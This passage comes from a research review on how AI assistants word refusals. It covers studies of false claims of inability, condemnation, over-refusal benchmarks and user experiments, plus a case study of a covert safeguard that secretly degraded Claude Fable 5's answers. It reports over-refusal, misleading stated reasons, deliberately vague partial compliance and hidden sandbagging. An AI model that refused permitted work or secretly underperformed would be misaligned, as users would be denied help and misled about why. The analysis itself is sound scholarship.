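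Claims of inability are much more common when requests are less dangerous. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, hand-labelled 3,500 replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. Pasch drew the sample from exchanges that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so it holds far more refusals than normal traffic. Technical refusals, which cite a model limitation or a lack of information, made up 17.8% of the replies, and ethical refusals made up 17.0%. Many of the technical refusals presumably gave a true reason, since a model without live data can't give today's gold price. Pasch did not count those that gave a false reason, and the labelling would miss some of them because a reply that cited both ethics and a technical limit counted as ethical.

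*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that assistants claim inabilities they may not have. Every two weeks, the researchers asked several models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social and political subjects. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and cited length in 69.8% of its refusals. For example, it declined to repeat the article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, saying the text was too long to be practical. That article is among the longest 3% in the collection, but GPT-4.1 repeated a longer one on more than 380 occasions. When the researchers cut refused articles to 19,000 characters, about the median length, some still drew refusals that cited length.

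Length therefore can't be the whole explanation, but that doesn't mean a hidden rule about the topic was the cause. GPT-4.1 refused articles about American political figures most often, but those articles may simply be long. It also refused some articles in one round and repeated them in another, so chance plays a part. Dai and colleagues treat the stated reasons as language the models have learned to use when refusing. Models also differ in how often they cite length, and only 5.2% of GPT-5's refusals did so.

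A model can also describe a policy as an inability. In an exchange quoted in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025), a model pressed about its rules calls an upper filter "a layer I can't touch" and says it is "structurally impossible" to confirm from inside that separate guidelines exist. The paper interprets this as presenting an outside policy as a built-in limit. That may be too harsh on the remark about the filter, because a model has no access to an outside classifier. The remark would mislead if the user took it to mean that the model lacked the knowledge to answer, when the developer had chosen to block the answer.

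None of these studies measures how often assistants say they can't do a task when they are declining because of a policy. To measure that, a researcher would need to know both that the model could do the task and that a policy stopped it.

### Admissions of doubt

Li and colleagues looked for hedges, meaning wording that softens a refusal, such as "I may not be able to do it", and found none in the 2,461 refusals. This result is less certain than it looks, because the human-coded sample also contained no hedges and so could not test whether GPT-5.5 would detect one. The requests also gave little reason for uncertainty, since a classifier had already labelled all of them unsafe.

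Even if the zero were reliable, it would not cover admissions that the decision to decline could be wrong, such as "The check may be mistaken." This kind of admission matters most to someone whose harmless request the system has flagged. It differs from "I may not be able to do it," which expresses doubt about whether the assistant will help. The scheme has no category for such admissions, and none of these studies counted them.

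Assistants express doubt more readily about their answers. In Pasch's sample, 21.7% of replies mentioned a technical limitation but attempted the task anyway. One such reply predicted a football line-up while warning that the prediction was uncertain. Only 2.9% raised an ethical concern and then went ahead. Both figures count warnings attached to answers rather than explanations for declining.

GPT-5 sometimes gave doubt as its reason for declining. It refused to repeat the Wikipedia article "Tech bro" because the text contained recent claims about real people that it could not verify and "that may be inaccurate". It expressed doubt about the article but not about its decision to refuse. Dai and colleagues also found that it repeated many other pages about public figures and recent events, so being unable to verify a claim was not enough to make it refuse.

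### Moral language

Li and colleagues found that ethics was the main reason in 70% of the refusals they coded. They distinguish ethical reasons from policy reasons by who takes responsibility for the decision. An assistant that cites its guidelines attributes the decision to the developer, while one that calls the request harmful presents the judgment as its own. OpenAI objected to something similar in its 2025 Model Spec, in an example about erotica where the assistant defended a company policy with its own arguments.

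In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) analysed how chatbots word their refusals of unsafe requests. The replies tended to begin with an apology, followed by moral instruction about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Li and colleagues found that apologies fell from 94% of refusals in GPT-4o to 4% in GPT-5.3, while explicit condemnation of the request or the user's intent rose from 4% to 61%.

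Condemnation may be fair when the request is plainly malicious, as many in this set were, but it wrongly accuses the user when the model mistakes a harmless request for a malicious one. The study doesn't show whether models soften their language in those cases. In the suicide and self-harm category, the closest to the nurse's question, models showed more sympathy than elsewhere but still condemned the request in about 40% of refusals, even though British clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

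A sympathetic refusal can also imply an accusation. When a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggested professional help for anyone "experiencing thoughts about harming others". A novelist who asked the same question would learn that the assistant suspected them of planning violence.

### Blind refusal

An assistant may also discuss the merits of a case and then refuse anyway. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) created 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. In most of them, the rule had an obvious defect, for instance that the body that made it had no authority to do so or that it was applied retroactively. In a control group, the rule was fair and properly applied.

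Across 18 model configurations, the assistants declined 75.4% of the requests involving a defective rule. These refusals include replies that offered sympathy or general information but no usable help. In 56.5% of the refusals, the assistant discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. The true share is probably lower, because the language model that coded the replies labeled them as containing such discussion more often than human reviewers did.

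If an assistant tells a tenant that a landlord's rule may be unfair and then declines to help, the tenant learns what it thinks of the rule but not why it declined. But the coding model marked about 70% of the unhelpful replies as also citing a separate harm, such as legal trouble or physical danger, though Pattison and colleagues think this figure is too high. Among requests that needed no dangerous knowledge, assistants still declined 59.6%.

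Assistants helped users break defective rules in 24.6% of cases and fair ones in only 4.2%, so Pattison and colleagues slightly overstate their finding when they conclude that models treat all rule-breaking alike. But if a model has mainly learned to refuse anything that resembles rule-breaking, its warning to the tenant about legal trouble is a rationalised explanation. A model that refused because of the legal risk could write the same warning. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to remove the legal risk from the request and see whether the model still refused.

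## Experiments on how people react to being declined

A tenant may find a warning about legal trouble satisfactory even if legal risk had nothing to do with the assistant's refusal. To learn how people react to such messages, researchers randomly assign them to read different versions of a reply, then compare how the groups rate the assistant or how often they follow its answers. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between groups probably comes from the wording.

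In these experiments, researchers usually write the replies in advance and choose which requests the assistant will decline. The refusals don't come from an internal risk signal, so there is no actual trigger for the stated reason to match. This design works for testing whether people like being given a reason, but it makes it hard to test whether they learn why the assistant declined.

### What a reason adds

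People dislike a refusal that comes with nothing else. In *As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024), Wester, Schrills and colleagues compared four styles of declining:

- The baseline style only declines, as in "I am sorry, but I'm unable to provide the information".
- The factual style adds a reason.
- The diverting style offers something related, as in "While I can't provide specifics on A, I can discuss B".
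- The opinionated style stresses that the request is inappropriate.

One study covered requests beyond the model's technical ability, and the other covered requests restricted by policy. Participants found the baseline style more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style, which needs no reason. People may therefore value an alternative at least as much as an explanation.

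Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how much giving a reason helps when an assistant repeatedly declines to answer. The assistant declines because it lacks a reliable answer, so these replies are abstentions, although the paper calls them refusals. In February 2026, 599 US adults each read 18 general-knowledge questions and watched a reply to each appear as if a model were typing it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies months earlier. Some answers were true, some were plausible but false, and in four of the five groups some replies were abstentions. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

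| Group | True answers | False answers | Abstentions | Satisfaction with abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 9 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Rare, no reason | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Rare, with a reason | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Frequent, no reason | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Frequent, with a reason | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.41 |

After "I'm unable to answer that question", the assistant gave a reason in half a sentence, saying either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Adding the reason raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when abstentions were rare. When they were frequent, the rise was only 0.18, which could easily be due to chance.

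People in the "frequent" group saw each of the two reasons twice, while people in the "rare" group saw each once, so the frequent group may have tired of the stock phrases rather than of the abstentions. If so, a more specific reason could keep its value for longer. The experiment can't separate the effect of repeated phrases from the effect of frequent abstentions.

The assistant declined in 11% of replies in the "rare" condition and 22% in the "frequent" condition. Both rates are also high for an assistant that declines because of a safety signal, since the signal in the worked example flagged fewer than 3% of requests. People whose work resembles misuse, such as computer security specialists, are the most likely to experience something like the "rare" condition.

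The reasons given for abstaining in this experiment were false. Nahar and colleagues rotated the abstentions across the questions, and no model had looked for information and found it insufficient or conflicting. They warn readers not to take the explanations as reports of a model's internal state. By the definitions used here, the explanations were rationalised, and participants preferred them to no explanation. Which of the two reasons participants read made no difference to their ratings. A developer who chose messages by satisfaction alone would therefore have no reason to prefer a true explanation to an invented one.

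### Why people prefer a false answer to none

All four groups that saw abstentions were most satisfied with true answers, rating them about 3.8, compared with about 3.0 for false answers and 1.91 for the best-liked abstentions. Participants preferred false answers to abstentions even though they could partly tell which answers were false, rating the accuracy of false answers at about 3.1 and true ones at about 3.9.

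This result is understandable because nobody told the participants which answers were false, and 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, so they were choosing between no answer and one that might be right. Unlike an abstention, a doubtful answer gives people something to check. When Nahar and colleagues asked afterwards whether people would rather get some answer than none, the average response was 3.03, which shows no clear preference.

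Participants also had no stake in whether the answers were correct. A nurse who acts on a wrong figure for a lethal dose may kill someone, and would presumably be far less satisfied with the answer on finding out. Participants rated how a reply felt in the first few seconds, which is also when people rate replies for developers. Nahar and colleagues point out that training on such ratings may reward guessing.

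Across all 18 replies, average satisfaction was 3.38 with no abstentions and 3.21 with rare, explained ones. The published group averages imply about 3.13 for rare abstentions without a reason, so explaining them reversed only about a third of the drop in satisfaction.

Nahar and colleagues combined 13 ratings of qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness into an overall rating of the assistant, and found no significant difference between the five groups. They cite a similar 2023 study by Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people considered a system that withheld uncertain predictions just as competent and trustworthy as one that always gave a prediction. A developer can therefore let an assistant abstain occasionally with little risk to its reputation, at least over a session of 18 questions.

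When the assistant sometimes abstained, participants rated its remaining answers no more accurate, and the assistant no more confident in them, than when it never abstained. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people don't automatically see caution as discernment. But participants were right not to trust the remaining answers more, because half of those answers were false in every group. The abstentions removed true and false answers equally, as those of a badly calibrated assistant would. The experiment doesn't test an assistant that abstains mostly when it would have been wrong. Such an assistant's other answers would be better, and people might notice.

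The people who most disliked abstaining were also those it could help most. Before the experiment, participants answered six questions about their need for cognitive closure, or how strongly they want a definite answer. High scorers preferred the assistant that never abstained by 0.41 points, while low scorers had no significant preference. High scorers also perceived a smaller difference in accuracy between true and false answers, 0.72 points compared with 0.93 for low scorers.

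### Partial compliance and its honesty problem

An assistant can avoid much of this displeasure by withholding help without appearing to decline. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared that approach with four others, using replies that GPT-4o wrote.

| Strategy | What the assistant does | Does the user learn that help is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines briefly | Yes |
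| Explanation-based refusal | Declines and gives a reason | Yes |
| Redirection | Declines the specific request and offers related information | Yes |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague or incomplete information without any statement of refusal | No |
| Full compliance | Answers in full | Nothing is missing |

In one experiment, 480 people each judged eight replies, making 3,840 judgments. Before each reply, participants read a question and a motive to adopt for asking it. For example, one question was a request for classic jokes. In one version the participant was a humorist compiling a light-hearted coffee-table book, and in the other someone looking for jokes to turn against a group of people. Participants then read the reply and rated it for helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency, frustration and several other qualities.

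People liked full compliance best, whatever their assigned motive. Partial compliance came next, and it lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explanations and redirection ranked between partial compliance and direct refusal, with explanations slightly ahead, especially on transparency. Zheng and colleagues modelled redirection on the diverting style, which was popular in the earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues, so its ranking below explanations is surprising. The value of an alternative probably depends on how closely it matches what the person wanted.

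The motive made little difference to the ratings. The best predictor was whether the reply matched the participant's expectations, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people reported the match in the same survey as their other reactions. Someone pleased with a reply may say afterwards that they expected it. When Zheng and colleagues looked at refusals alone, participants with a harmful motive reacted more negatively than those with an innocent one. This doesn't show that false positives do little harm, because the participants were playing a part and none of them had a real patient or a deadline.

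Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way for assistants to be safe without being unpleasant. The problem is that, by their own description, the reply "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", which creates what they call an "illusion of compliance".

A nurse who gets three paragraphs on overdoses, but isn't told that the dose has been left out, is under this illusion. Anthropic's constitution forbids such a reply, and under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec it could count as a lie by omission.

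Staying silent has some advantages. Zheng and colleagues compare partial compliance to the tactful vagueness people use to avoid straining a relationship, and few would call a host a liar for changing the subject. Silence also avoids accusing anyone and gives an attacker no clear sign that a safeguard has intervened. But a guest usually recognises tact and can press for an answer. The nurse can't, because the reply works only if the nurse doesn't notice the refusal. Silence also hides false positives from the developer, since people can't report a refusal they don't know about.

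Partial compliance also lowered transparency ratings by less than half as much as a direct refusal did, so people rated the reply that concealed a refusal as more open than the reply that admitted one. Another question asked people how far the assistant had complied with the request. This came closest to testing whether they noticed the omission, but someone can find an answer thin without realising that the assistant held something back on purpose.

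#### Would admitting the omission spoil the effect?

An assistant can comply partially without deceiving the user. It could give the same three paragraphs and add, "I've left out the lethal dose because an automated safety check flagged this question." The nurse would still get the general information and would know to look for the figure elsewhere. We don't yet know whether people would like this reply as much as one that leaves out the dose without saying so.

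In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people rated redirection, which includes an admission, lower than partial compliance. But the two responses differ in content as well as candour. Redirection may offer to discuss a safer topic, while partial compliance gives general information on the topic the person asked about. Either difference could explain the lower ratings.

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), an experiment on doubtful facts, offers better evidence that candour does little harm. The researchers gave 148 IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which about 43% of the individual claims were wrong. One group read the original text, a second read it with the wrong claims highlighted, and a third read it with the right claims highlighted. For a fourth group, the researchers cut the wrong claims and marked each gap with "[..]". For the last group, they replaced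 the wrong claims with vaguer ones without marking the change, so that a move to Paris in 1950 became a move to another country in the 1950s.

Readers gave the text with marked gaps and the silently vague text the same average trust rating, 3.87 out of 5, so showing that something was missing did not visibly reduce trust. The original text averaged 3.22, and the text with its errors highlighted averaged 3.23. Readers of the two edited versions were also better at judging whether a statement about the person was correct. They were right 86% of the time with marked gaps and 90% with vagueness, compared with 66% when the errors were highlighted.

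With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest negative effect. The researchers also used human fact-checks to decide what to hide, so they removed only false material. An assistant that relied on a fallible signal would also remove true and harmless material, and people who discovered this might trust it less. The marker "[..]" also shows that text is missing without explaining why. Do and Geyer had considered "[text removed due to uncertainty]" instead. The six people they consulted cared more about knowing that text was missing than about knowing why, and most preferred the shorter marker because it was less distracting.

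In a direct test, researchers could give everyone the same general information about overdoses and tell half of them, in one added sentence, that the assistant had left out the dose. They could then compare satisfaction between the two groups and count how many people in each went on to look for the dose.

#### How models and reward models treat it

Assistants seldom use partial compliance unprompted. Zheng and colleagues collected replies from nine models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and had GPT-4o sort them into the five strategies. The models used partial compliance less often than the other ways of withholding help. When the prompt stated a motive, they answered harmless-looking questions if the motive was innocent and refused in various ways if it was harmful.

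The team then tested six reward models, which score replies so that developers can train assistants to give higher-scoring ones. One of the six was GPT-4o, used as a judge. The models often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of withholding help, and several ranked direct refusal first when the motive was harmful. Their rankings also differed. For requests that looked harmful, two models scored full compliance highest whatever the motive.

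Zheng and colleagues want to close the gap they see between what users want and what training rewards. The gap may be a good thing when partial compliance is silent, because deliberate vagueness is a real fault and deserves a low score, even if reward models give that score only because the answer is unhelpful. The finding is more worrying if reward models would score an answer just as low when it gave the general information and admitted what was missing. The experiment did not test this, because none of its five strategies includes such an answer.

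### How people read expressions of doubt

An explanation for declining should also convey how sure the system is, and the evidence on that comes mostly from assistants that answered but expressed doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of those three groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

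| | No hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% | 64.7% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 | – |

The people without an AI weren't shown its answers, so their 58.4% is how often they reached the same answer independently. First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer correctly more often. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these were too small to be distinguished from chance. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still did much worse than people without an AI.

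The first-person hedge helped most but also made people least willing to use the product, so a company that tested wording by asking customers what they liked would probably choose the impersonal hedge or no hedge. Microsoft, whose researchers worked on the study, now gives first-person hedges as an example in its design guidance. The guidance also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need to be tested on a product's actual users.

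The first-person form is also inaccurate when an assistant declines because of a probe. "I'm not sure this is safe to answer" presents the doubt as the model's own, but the model never received the probe's score. "An automated check flagged this question" is accurate but impersonal, and people may pay less attention to it if the results for hedged answers carry over to refusals. They may not carry over, because a hedge is a warning to be careful with an answer, and someone whose request is declined has no answer.

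#### Small differences in wording

People treat similar phrases very differently. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the words that introduced it:

| Introduction to the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
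| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on "I would answer" as much as on "I'm fairly sure", even though "I would answer" expresses no particular confidence. Most people did not rely on answers given with "some uncertainty". If an assistant is 80% sure of an answer and truthfully mentions some uncertainty, many people will think the answer is close to worthless.

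The plain statement to the nurse, "The check may be mistaken", is just as easy to misread. A reader could take it to mean anything from a remote possibility to an even chance, and none of these experiments measured how readers interpreted it.

People can judge a model's answers better when the wording of its explanations matches its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues compared models' own confidence in their answers with the confidence people had after reading the models' explanations. With the models' ordinary explanations, readers' confidence was a worse guide to whether an answer was right than the models' own. When the researchers chose the style of explanation to match the model's confidence, this gap narrowed for all three models they tested. Readers' overall confidence came closer to the models' actual accuracy,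 and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Words can therefore convey an internal estimate to a reader fairly well. But the researchers had a number to match the words to, and the component that writes an assistant's refusals often doesn't have that number.

### What people believe about the cause

These experiments measure satisfaction, trust, reliance and accuracy on a task. None of them tests whether people correctly understand why an assistant declined their request.

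Kim and colleagues came closest when they asked the 186 people who had seen hedges when and why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. The researchers had in fact chosen at random which half of the questions got hedges. Most people (102) thought the AI had been unable to answer the question, for example because it found nothing or found conflicting sources. Ten blamed the question's difficulty. A few thought the AI wanted to avoid liability or seem more human, or that it had restrictions on giving medical advice. Three said its makers had programmed it to hedge, and one of them guessed that a message appeared whenever "some sort of certainty variable" fell below a set level, which is a fair description of how a real assistant might work.

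Nobody could have guessed the true cause, so the answers are best read as people's existing assumptions. By default, people take an expression of doubt to mean a lack of knowledge. If a safety probe fires and the assistant tells a nurse "I'm not sure I can answer that," the nurse will probably conclude that it doesn't know the dose. The assistant would then have misled the nurse about its ability, even though it never claimed to be unable to answer.

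Wording also changed these beliefs. People who saw impersonal hedges were more likely than those who saw first-person hedges to blame conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%), while those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's limitations (20.7% against 7.4%). This matters when a request is harmless and the signal is at fault. "It isn't clear whether this is safe" may lead the nurse to think the question is the problem, while "our check can't tell whether this is safe" identifies the check as the source of the doubt.

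Asking people whether they feel informed doesn't show what they believe. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they understood what the AI's answers were based on and when the answers might be wrong. The average ratings were close to 4 out of 5 in every group, including the two in which hedges appeared at random and so didn't help identify errors. Do and Geyer asked similar questions and found no significant differences, even between people who saw every error highlighted and people who saw none of them highlighted.

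A proper test would need an assistant that records what triggered each refusal. Researchers could take requests that a known component had stopped, show each person one of several messages, and ask what they believe about each of the four claims an explanation can make. They could then check the answers against the system's log and its measured error rate. With about 170 people per message, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who identify the cause. Testing all five messages to the nurse would therefore take around 850 people, somewhat more than Nahar and colleagues recruited.

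People's next steps would be just as informative. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), by Bondi and colleagues, offers a model for this from conservation. Conservationists use motion-triggered cameras that produce many blank photographs. An AI system can filter these out, passing a photograph to a person when it is unsure whether there is an animal in it. Bondi and colleagues varied the message that person saw about the system's decision to pass on the photograph, and judged the messages by how accurately people then classified the photographs. For the nurse, the equivalent measure is whether the message leads to a useful next step, such as rewording the question, reporting a mistake or calling a poison centre.

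## Over-refusal and user complaints in deployed products

In the experiments on wording, researchers chose which requests the assistant would decline, whereas in a commercial product a classifier or the model's own training determines this. Product users also have real work to finish when they are refused. The evidence from products is less orderly than an experiment's because it consists mostly of developers' test scores and users' votes and complaints.

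### Measuring over-refusal

An over-refusal benchmark is a set of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model's score is the share it refuses. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contains 250 safe prompts that they wrote by hand. Some use words that also have a violent meaning, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Another 200 prompts are unsafe but closely resemble the safe ones, so a model that answers everything also does badly.

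OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, generates over-refusal test prompts automatically. A language model produces harmful requests and rewrites them as harmless ones that still sound alarming. A panel of other models then removes any that they classify as harmful. The benchmark contains 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 that even strong models tend to refuse. However, the panel also removes harmless prompts that its members misclassify as harmful, and those are the most useful prompts for testing over-refusal.

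Neither benchmark resembles ordinary traffic. A model that refuses 5% of XSTest's safe prompts will refuse far less than 5% of the harmless requests users send, because most of those mention nothing alarming.

Anthropic tests its models on a set of its own, made up of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives these refusal rates:

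| Model | Through the API | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.01% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.91% |

On claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, Fable 5 receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company. With that prompt, it refused about 49 harmless requests in 10,000, compared with one through the API, the interface that developers' programs use. The share of harmful requests it handled safely also rose, from 96.94% to 98.51%. People who use claude.ai therefore meet more over-refusal than the API figure suggests, but they also get some extra safety.

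Even 0.49% is low, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 reports that this model also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Yet when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

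The scores and the complaint can both be right. Anthropic ran Fable 5 with its classifiers and model switching turned on, and counted the prompts that the model "declined to engage with". If a classifier sends a harmless request to a weaker model, which answers it, the user doesn't get the model they chose, but the test probably records no refusal.

### How users vote on refusals

A refusal rate doesn't measure how much users mind being refused. Chatbot Arena provides the best evidence of this from a working product. Its users vote for the better of two models' replies or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies from the site, then applied it to every reply in 49,938 comparisons.

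| Kind of reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%.

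Users seem to object more to not getting help than to moral language. Replies that raised an ethical concern and then did the task won about as often as normal answers. The table can't rule out that moral language annoys people more when no help follows it.

Technical refusals won twice as often as ethical ones, but this doesn't prove that users prefer being told that a model is unable to help. Pasch did not assign the refusals at random, so the two kinds answered different requests. Someone who asks for today's gold price can easily accept that a model has no live data, while someone who asks for a cruel joke may have been testing the model's limits and will vote for whichever model tells it. Even so, a developer who trained a model on such votes would reward it for claiming to be unable to do what a rule forbids, whenever users believed the claim.

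Pasch also found that ethical refusals lost less badly when the request was highly sensitive, such as one about illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request. Pasch measured detail by the reply's length and its similarity to the user's text. A false reason that was long and specific would score well on both. The votes also come only from the person who made the request, so they don't measure harm that an answer might have done to others.

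### Claude Fable 5 and its hidden safeguard

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It had previously offered models of this class only to selected organisations, because the models were skilled at hacking. Fable 5 came with classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output). When a classifier fired in one of Anthropic's apps, the next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the app notified the user of the switch.

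Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and that they would catch some harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch led to the weaker model, but the same question got a normal answer a day later.

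The system card described a further safeguard on requests to help develop frontier language models, for example by building the systems that train them. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic wrote that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective instead of switching to a different model.

The card named three ways of doing this, which Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* records. The system could rewrite the user's prompt before the model read it. It could apply steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. The user would receive an ordinary-looking answer that was worse than the model could have given. Anthropic's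 constitution forbids Claude from choosing to give such an answer, but here the company would cause it to.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It has since removed the passage containing this estimate from the card. If the affected organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their requests. Organisations that build AI probably send more traffic than average, which would lower that share, but it would still be many times higher than 0.03%.

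#### The protest and the reversal

AI researchers and policy experts objected within hours. According to Goldman, the critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Understanding AI reported that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called any model "categorically misaligned" if it became less intelligent without notifying the user.

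Some critics also opposed the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic was letting itself use the leading model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. That objection would apply equally to a safeguard that was visible to users.

On 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Requests flagged for AI development would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. The company revised the system card the next day and recorded the change at the front. It kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described the outcome as giving the critics "at least part of what they were asking for". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed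 the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal entirely.

#### The argument for hiding it

In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it originally chose an invisible safeguard because it could be narrower, which allowed the company to release the model quickly "with very few false positives". It said a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust.

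Visible blocks can cause more false positives. Attackers can learn from the blocks, so the classifier must also catch close variants of each dangerous request, and many of those are harmless. If attackers can't tell whether the classifier fired, they have nothing to guide their next attempt, and a narrow classifier may be enough. When Anthropic reversed the policy and made blocks visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

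However, secrecy may work least well against the people it targets. A rival laboratory can give Fable 5 many engineering tasks with known answers, compare its results with other models' and notice that it does unexpectedly badly on one subject, while a student who asks a single question has nothing to compare. The claim about false positives also rested on the company's own estimate, which users could not correct.

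#### What users lose when nobody tells them

Suppose a graduate student asks Fable 5 why a training run keeps failing, and the classifier wrongly flags the question. With an open fallback, the student reads the notice, gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and can try another company's model. With the hidden safeguard, the student gets plausible but weak advice, may spend days following it, and may wrongly blame the original idea. The student has no reason to go elsewhere, because the advice looks like the model's best answer.

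The safeguard also harms people whose requests it never touches. Once they know that Anthropic sometimes secretly weakens answers, anyone working near AI development has reason to suspect every poor answer, including the many that are ordinary mistakes. Understanding AI reported a related worry that academic researchers would no longer be able to benchmark the model. A low score could reflect either the model's ability or the safeguard.

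Whether openness justifies more false positives depends on how much worse a hidden block is than an open one. Suppose a hidden block wrongly affects 3 requests in 10,000, while an open block has to be broader and wrongly affects 9. The open block is then better if secretly weakened advice does more than three times as much damage as an answer from a model the user knows to be weaker. That seems likely for anyone who acts on the advice, because the weaker model, Opus 4.8, is still strong and will often give a good answer.

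Secretly weakening Mythos 5 also had technical side effects. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress. Anthropic says its measures of distress did not increase with the version it launched.

### How often the classifiers stepped in

Outside testers encountered the open safeguards far more often than the launch figure suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected several of their results, which appear here with Anthropic's own.

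| Where | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Live use, according to Anthropic | Sessions with a fallback | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | Tasks with a fallback | About 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test run by Anthropic | Attempts with a fallback | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | Tasks refused | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Questions refused | Nearly 100% |

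These figures are compatible because most sessions never touch on biology or computer security, so a classifier can block almost every question on those subjects and still leave 95% of sessions unaffected. For a microbiologist, the relevant rate at launch was close to the figures at the bottom of the table. The explanation "this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions" would be true but would badly mislead the microbiologist.

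The results also suggest that, on exam questions, falling back to a weaker model preserves almost all the accuracy that a plain refusal would lose. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93.18% accuracy when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers had stopped. Counting those questions as failures lowered the score to 55.56%.

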